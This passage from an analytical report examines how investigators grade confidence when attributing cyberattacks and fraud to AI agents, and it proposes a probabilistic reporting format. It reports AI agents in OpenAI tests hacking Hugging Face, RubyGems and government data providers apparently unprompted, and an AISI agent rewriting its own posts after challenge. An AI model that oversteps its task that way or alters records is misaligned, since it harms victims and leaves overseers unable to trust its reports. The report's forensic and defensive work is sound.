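The rest of the report isn't always consistent with this. Its opening says that "the agents" tried to hack public data providers on three occasions, which sounds like one group. Cable and colleagues also describe the attempt on the Australian institute as part of the first reported case of agents hacking a government, but a note just above says only that it was "likely overlapping" with the break-ins that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that day. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement in those break-ins. The caution seems justified,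 since Albanese spoke of infiltrated websites and Cable and colleagues saw no sign that the attempts they found had worked.

A timeline at the top of the report marks the evidence for each event as "higher" or "moderate" confidence. Neither the timeline nor the summary defines the two levels, so readers can tell only that "higher" ranks above "moderate". According to the summary, the evidence from November 2025 is "weaker", and the authors are "less confident" that the same agents were involved. It is also unclear which claim the levels apply to. A "moderate" mark could mean that an AI agent may not have made the requests, that a different group of agents may have made them, or that the agents may not have been OpenAI's.

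The text is more helpful than the confidence labels. For example, Cable and colleagues report that the main run of requests, which had begun in mid-April, collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were unrelated. They also write that the evidence is "consistent with, but does not prove" the idea that the agents learned this behavior during training. That is fair, but the evidence may fit just as well with the agents improvising each time.

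### A database with defined grades

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), he admits that the list has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong" and invites corrections. The grades are therefore one project's reading of published reports, not the findings of an official body.

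Unlike the other schemes, this one defines its levels. The version of 17 November has 289 incidents.

| Grade | Incidents | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used, with evidence such as provider records or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as machine-written code |
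| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim |

The definitions are clear enough to apply to a new case. Kitts and colleagues inferred AI use from the RubyGems packages, so the attribution would have been roughly "strong" at first and "confirmed" once OpenAI answered.

A separate label records how much of the attack the AI carried out. AI ran 25 attacks on its own, was "semi-autonomous" in 67 and assisted a human in the other 197. Keeping the labels separate is sensible because a "confirmed" case may not involve an AI acting on its own. For example, the 2024 fraud in which criminals deceived the engineering firm Arup with a fake video call is "confirmed", but the AI only assisted.

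The grade covers only whether attackers used AI. An entry marked "Ran on its own" and "Confirmed" looks as though someone has confirmed the autonomy, but the definition of "Confirmed" requires only a statement that AI was involved. The degree of autonomy has no grade of its own, although it is often harder to establish, as the argument over Anthropic's 80–90% figure showed. From the headline totals alone, anywhere from none to all 25 of the independent attacks could be "confirmed", though a reader can count them from the individual entries.

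An incident can also be graded "confirmed" on the word of one organisation. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed incidents depend on a single publisher or on an entry in another incident database. This may be unavoidable for provider records, since nobody else has them.

AI did at least part of the attack work itself in none of the 27 incidents listed for 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 so far in 2026. According to Miessler's site, these are counts of published reports. Some of the rise could come from companies now looking harder for AI agents and having more reason to publicise them. An investigator also cannot use 79 in 177 as the prior probability that AI did part of a new attack, because the list leaves out every attack in which nobody suspected AI, presumably most attacks.

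### Agent, provider and intent

In July, before anyone knew who had broken into its systems, Hugging Face did well to separate the agent from its provider when attributing the attack. It said that an autonomous agent framework had attacked it but, in a passage quoted by Willison, added, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one without any. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attacker was an unreleased model in its own test, which was neither. Because Hugging Face had not assigned a confidence level to any provider, the mistake did not affect its main finding that an agent was responsible.

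The schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Levels defined? | Was it an AI agent? | Whose agent? | Did anyone ask for the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | No | Not considered | Not considered | Four possible purposes, ungraded |
| Hugging Face | No | Stated as fact | Unknown, and said so | Treated as a hostile attacker |
| Von Arx and colleagues | No | Stated as fact | "Appear to be" OpenAI's | A "best guess" about the task |
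| Kitts and colleagues | No | Stated as fact | "We believe" OpenAI's | Reason for the agents' choices unknown |
| Cable and colleagues | Not in the timeline or summary | "Apparently" | Two of three targets linked | Hacking arose from ordinary tasks |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | Yes | AI use graded, autonomy labelled | Model named in 119 of 289, ungraded | Not graded |

The only scheme with defined levels grades the broadest claim, that attackers used AI in some way. Investigators who asked narrower questions expressed their confidence in words they did not define. None of them gave a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for these attributions, even though OpenAI has settled several of them.

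The evidence is weakest on intent. Kitts and colleagues say they don't know why the agents chose RubyGems, because the agents' reasoning is internal to OpenAI. Cable and colleagues infer from the data the agents sought that nobody had asked them to hack. The inference is plausible, since someone who wanted a break-in would have little reason to spend weeks looking up public statistics. But OpenAI's instructions to its agents are in its own files, and the company has publicly described them only as "benign tasks".

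The same small group of investigators has correctly identified who operated the agents twice, in the wiki and RubyGems cases. Two correct answers are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 22%, and OpenAI chose to confirm both. If the group is wrong about another case, OpenAI may be the only organisation able to show it.

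## A reporting format for acts that may be an AI system's

None of the investigators in the 2026 cases gave a probability, but older scales contain most of what a better report needs. The format proposed below combines seven parts, some of which have much more support than others. Nobody has tested the combination.

| Part | Where it comes from | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A separate grade for each proposition | Forensic science | Arithmetic, since several claims together are less probable than any one of them. Untested on readers |
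| Named rivals, including "a person using AI tools" and "a plain script" | Forensic science | Detector experiments for the script, none for the person |
| A probability word with its number | Intelligence analysis and climate assessment | Experiments with thousands of readers |
| A confidence rating with its reason | Intelligence analysis and climate assessment | Readers misuse the bare rating. The reason is untested |
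| Evidence that would change the judgment | ODNI's directive | Untested |
| A date and a revision date | Incident-reporting laws | Untested |
| The writer's own interest | Scientific journals | Untested for attributions |

### From the evidence to a number

In an invented case, an online shoe shop receives 212 refund claims through its support chat in six days, each saying that a parcel never arrived. The courier's photographs show every parcel at the right door, so the shop can state as fact that the claims are false. Whether an AI agent made them is a separate question, and so is whether anyone told the agent to lie.

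*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, has useful wording for reporting who asked for an action. It sorts an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started by itself, and those that can't be classified. In the shop's case, the instruction might have been "say the parcel never came", "get my money back" or just "keep track of my orders".

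The proposition must also name the right unit. If five interchangeable agents shared the work, removing any one of them would have changed nothing, because the others would have sent its claims. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a design for recording what groups of agents do, call the deliberate use of this trick "attribution laundering". They propose a measure of it. Let v be the fall in the probability of harm when an investigator replays the events without certain agents. Then

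ρ = [v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)] / v(all agents)

Removing all five interchangeable agents prevents the harm, but removing only one does not, so ρ is 1. In a chain of three agents where every step is necessary, ρ is (1 − 3)/1 = −2. When ρ is near 1, the investigator should grade a claim about the whole group of agents rather than about one session. Nobody has yet calibrated the measure on cases with known answers.

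The report next lists rival explanations, including a separate entry for a plain script. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) shows why scripts need their own entry. The study used more than 14,000 human sessions, 5,000 simulated bot sessions and 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser. Detectors with only "human" and "bot" categories classified 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human, and adding a third category for agents removed this gap. The human sessions came from an existing dataset and the agent sessions from ten web tasks, so the detectors may partly have learned to distinguish the tasks rather than humans from agents.

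The shop's staff noticed that the claimants gave sensible, varied answers to unexpected questions, and that they replied within about six seconds at any hour, often in a dozen chats at once. The table gives an invented probability of each clue for each candidate. The last column is the product of the entries in each row, divided by the sum of the products for all rows.

| Candidate | Share of similar fraud | Sensible, varied answers | Six-second replies at all hours | Probability |
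|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 10% | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| People using AI tools | 50% | 90% | 1.5% | 11% |
| Plain script | 10% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| People without AI | 30% | 90% | 0.3% | 1% |

This treats the two clues as independent for each candidate. It also assumes that the list is complete, which investigators can rarely be sure of. If the shop sets aside 2% for explanations nobody has thought of, the agent's share falls to 85%.

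### A sample statement

The shop's statement could read as follows, with probability words from ODNI's table:

> **False refund claims, 3–8 November 2026. Version 1, 16 November 2026.** Between 3 and 8 November, 203 customer accounts made 212 false refund claims in our support chat for parcels they said had not arrived. The courier had photographed every parcel at the correct address. It is very likely (about 85%) that an AI agent wrote and sent the messages without a person approving each one. The alternatives are people using AI tools (11%), a plain script (1%), people without AI (1%) and something we have not thought of (2%). We assumed that agents are behind 10% of this kind of fraud. If the true share is 3%, our figure falls to 64%, and if it is 30%, our figure rises to 94%. Our confidence in the 85% is moderate because we have complete chat logs but the 10% is a guess. If an agent sent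 the messages, it is likely (about 70%) that someone told it to claim refunds for parcels that had arrived, mainly because 171 of the accounts were less than two weeks old. The alternatives are that customers asked a shopping assistant to get their money back and it invented the missing parcels (25%), or that it made the claims without any such request (5%). Our confidence in this is low because we have not seen the instructions. The chance that an agent sent the messages and that someone told it to lie is about 60%. We do not know which company's model the agent used or who operated it, and we give no odds on either. A model provider's session log would show whether a person chose the replies. From 17 November, we will put a different reference code in each reply to a suspicious claim so that a provider can search for it. Instructions that ask for a refund without mentioning a missing parcel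 would lower the 70% to about 30%. Proof that a call centre typed the replies would lower the 85% to almost nothing. Our insurance covers planned fraud by outsiders, so we gain if readers believe that someone planned this. We will revise this statement on 30 November, or within a day of a provider's answer if that comes sooner. It expires on 31 December.

The idea of using codes comes from Chocron and colleagues, whose example is a returns code in a support message. They report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to hide. The shop probably couldn't send the request itself, because only an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, can make requests under the method. The method also works only while the agent is still writing in, and providers keep logs for a limited time, so a revision date should fall before the useful records expire.

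The shop gives no odds on the provider because it has no evidence about who the provider is. Naming the company with the largest market share would be a defensible guess, but readers would take it as a finding.

### How sure to be before acting

Suppose acting on a false attribution does harm F, and failing to act on a true one does harm M. At probability p, acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and holding back has an expected harm of pM. Acting is better when

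p > F / (F + M)

The harms in this table are invented, but their order should be fairly uncontroversial.

| Action | Proposition it depends on | F | M | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other shops | Someone is making false claims by chat | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Ask a provider to search its logs | The agent used that provider's model | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Name the provider in public | The agent used that provider's model | 19 | 1 | 95% |

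The actions don't all depend on the same claim. Other shops need the warning whether or not an AI agent is involved, so the 85% figure is irrelevant to it. The two actions that concern a provider do depend on the same claim, but asking privately requires much less confidence than publishing, because a private question does little harm to an innocent company. An investigator who is 50% sure should ask the provider privately before deciding whether to publish.

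To succeed in an English civil court, a claim must be judged more likely true than not, and the claimant also has to decide whether suing is worth the money. A suit that costs £30,000, win or lose, and would recover £50,000 makes financial sense only if the chance of winning is above 60%. That chance may be well below the probability that the claim is true, since the court may not accept the evidence. The shop has no one to sue because nobody has identified an operator.

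Sardianos and colleagues set thresholds by the kind of evidence instead of by probability.

| Tier | Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account pieced together from the record | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nothing is altered or missing | A description of what the record contains |
| E2 | E1, plus replays that test whether removing an agent prevents the harm | A claim about the cause |
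| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent witnesses in separate organisations | Naming the person or organisation the agents acted for |

These rules would prevent an investigator from naming a culprit based on one company's logs alone, which is a good defence against a false flag. But if nobody set up sealed recording before the act, every finding stays at E0, however much evidence turns up later. The shop's statement would count only as a hypothesis, and so would the RubyGems report, which turned out to be right about OpenAI. The tiers suit a court or a regulator better than a shop deciding whether to warn its neighbours.

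To establish which state's system carried out an operation, Malik and colleagues would accept a preponderance of independent technical markers, none of them sufficient alone. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) add in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that any standard needs a rule against claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state can't test. Such a rule would exclude some true accusations, since intelligence agencies' best evidence often comes from sources they won't reveal.

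### Grades on a deadline

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to establish "a reasonable belief" that one has. California's SB 53, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces, allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

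Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, calls the 72-hour rule a "timing trap" and reads California's law as requiring actual knowledge. Neither "reasonable belief" nor actual knowledge has a numerical threshold. If investigators estimate a 40% chance that a developer's agent caused an incident, the developer has to decide whether the 72 hours have begun. The European Union's AI Act has the same difficulty, since Sardianos and colleagues describe it as requiring companies to characterise a causal link that is established or "reasonably likely". Vague triggers also give companies a reason not to write down an estimate, because a dated estimate of 40% could later be used to show when the belief began.

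Both states require a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Neither form has a field for confidence, but a developer could put a grade in the short statement. Three days into an investigation, it might write: "It is likely (55–80%) that an agent running on our model sent these commands. We have not finished reading the session logs and will update this by 20 January."

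The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared three incidents from the summer of 2026, and the dates show how much an early report can miss. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models on 21 July, so a report due 72 hours after the disclosure would have left the provider blank. AISI's security team received its alert on 28 July and published a preliminary account a week later, within California's limit but outside New York's. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, and the affected organisations hadn't noticed them. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't shorten the delay before an incident is discovered.

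Both laws let developers amend a report but don't require it, so a provisional grade may stay on file long after the developer has better information. That is a good reason for a first report to include a date for its revision.

Amended reports would also let the state offices check companies' estimates without learning the truth about each incident. Revisions to well-calibrated estimates should average out to zero. If first reports put the chance of an AI agent's involvement at 60% on average and final reports on the same incidents put it at 85%, the first reports were too cautious. The offices would need a final figure for every incident, since companies might amend only the reports that make them look bad. The public can't do this check because both states exempt the reports from disclosure, but the offices could include the average change in the anonymised summaries they must publish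 from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

### Who is speaking

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) examines one incident from the positions of the firm that deployed the system, the provider of the model, and an outside regulator or response team. They can reach different conclusions because they have different evidence. Lowenstein Sandler adds that the parties holding the records have "divergent interests" in how others read them. A reader therefore needs to know what evidence the speaker had and what they stand to gain.

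Security firms sell protection, and attributing an attack to AI gets them more publicity. Analysts can account for this commercial interest by giving a firm's attribution a lower likelihood ratio. Suppose a firm says an AI agent was responsible in 90% of the cases where one was, and in 5% of the cases where one wasn't. Its statement then has a likelihood ratio of 18. If the hope of publicity raises the false attribution rate from 5% to 30%, the ratio falls to 3. The firm can recover most of the difference by publishing its evidence.

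Providers may gain from silence, which spares them lawsuits and awkward questions from customers. If 80% of responsible providers and 60% of uninvolved ones would decline to comment, silence has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. A provider can also gain from a dramatic account, because a model that can break into thirty organisations will look capable.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's law protects whistleblowers and bars the largest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. That ban doesn't cover silence or statements about ordinary fraud. Victims can report serious incidents themselves through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which accepts confidential reports from both the public and developers.

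A human culprit has a strong reason to blame the AI, since readers blame a person much less when an AI chose the method. An operator's claim that "the agent did it by itself" therefore needs support from records the operator couldn't have edited.

Agents also explain their own actions. Sardianos and colleagues call an agent's explanation of its own reasoning an artifact that needs explaining, and exclude it from their account of causes. Their design starts from the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects". For example, AISI's agent rewrote its own public posts after someone challenged them. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to consider whether agents need the ability to edit systems that may later serve as evidence.

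### Testing the format on known answers

Nayak and colleagues say that no labelled dataset exists for fitting their scores for state cyber operations. They call for a collection of attributed operations whose culprits have been verified, and for data on the timing of attacks run by AI and by people. Real cases with known culprits will accumulate slowly, so testing with staged cases would be quicker.

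Researchers could set up a mock shop and collect refund requests from four groups, made up of AI agents, people using chatbots, people without them, and scripts. They would tell some agents to pass as human and some people to pass as agents. Every participant's computer would keep a full log. Graders would see only what a real shop sees and would give a probability for each proposition. The researchers would then score the grades against the logs.

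The share of claimants that are agents should vary between batches, and the graders shouldn't know it. If the share is always half, a grader who learns to assume even odds will do well in the test and badly in a shop where agents make one claim in a hundred. Asking graders for a likelihood ratio as well as a probability would show whether their mistakes come from misreading the clues or misjudging the share.

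Graders also need evidence beyond the text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of blind tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written texts and 64% of human ones. An "AI" verdict from such a lecturer has a likelihood ratio of 0.57/0.36, or about 1.6, which raises a 50% probability of AI authorship to only 61%.

Several studies from 2026 supply parts of this test, although most concern ordinary web browsing. Wang and colleagues published the materials from their comparison of browsing agents with students. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their classifier scored 0.9994 when it used behaviour and 0.82 when it used browser details alone. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) collected records from agents, people and ordinary web crawlers under the same instructions. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) released labelled records from 14 models and reported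 scores of up to 0.96 for identifying the model.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the conditions of a real attack. It uses decoy services that release what an attacker wants only after the attacker does something that helps identify it. One decoy requires a written change record before it releases passwords, and a classifier compares the record's wording with samples from known models. Decoys can also identify the software around the model. Some programs mask passwords before the model reads them, so an agent that tries to log in with the masked version reveals which program it runs in. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right program out of four 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names no longer helped identify them, but their writing still did.

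These figures measure how well the method tells agents apart. There was no human comparison group, and a classifier that must choose the nearest of 15 models would match a human attacker to one of them too. None of the four studies seems to include people using AI tools as a separate group, although they are the hardest alternative to rule out.

### False precision and changing base rates

On its own, "85%" would make a guess look more scientific than it is, but the shop's statement also gives a range of 64% to 94% and the reason for it. ODNI's "very likely" on its own would have meant 80–95%, a narrower range than the evidence supports. Readers may still remember the 85% and forget the range. If the range covers most of the scale, the investigator should leave out the best estimate and say that they can't give odds.

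The worry that AI systems change too fast is partly right, because clues go out of date as well as base rates. A single instruction can also remove a clue, as when Wang and colleagues told the agents to type with individual keystrokes and Claude complied. *Known By Their Actions* finds that its classifier can be updated quickly and with few resources, but only after someone has collected labelled records from the new model. No outsider can do that for a model its developer hasn't released, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

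A stale base rate matters more when the other evidence is weak. The shop's two clues together are about 60 times more probable if an agent made the claims than if one of the listed rivals did. Suppose the odds that an agent is behind this kind of fraud double in six months, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. With a likelihood ratio of 60, the probability rises from 87% to 93%, which would change few decisions. With a ratio of 5, it rises from 36% to 53%, making the agent slightly more likely than all the rivals combined. An attribution that rests on weak evidence therefore needs an earlier expiry date, and should state its likelihood ratio so that readers can apply a newer base rate.
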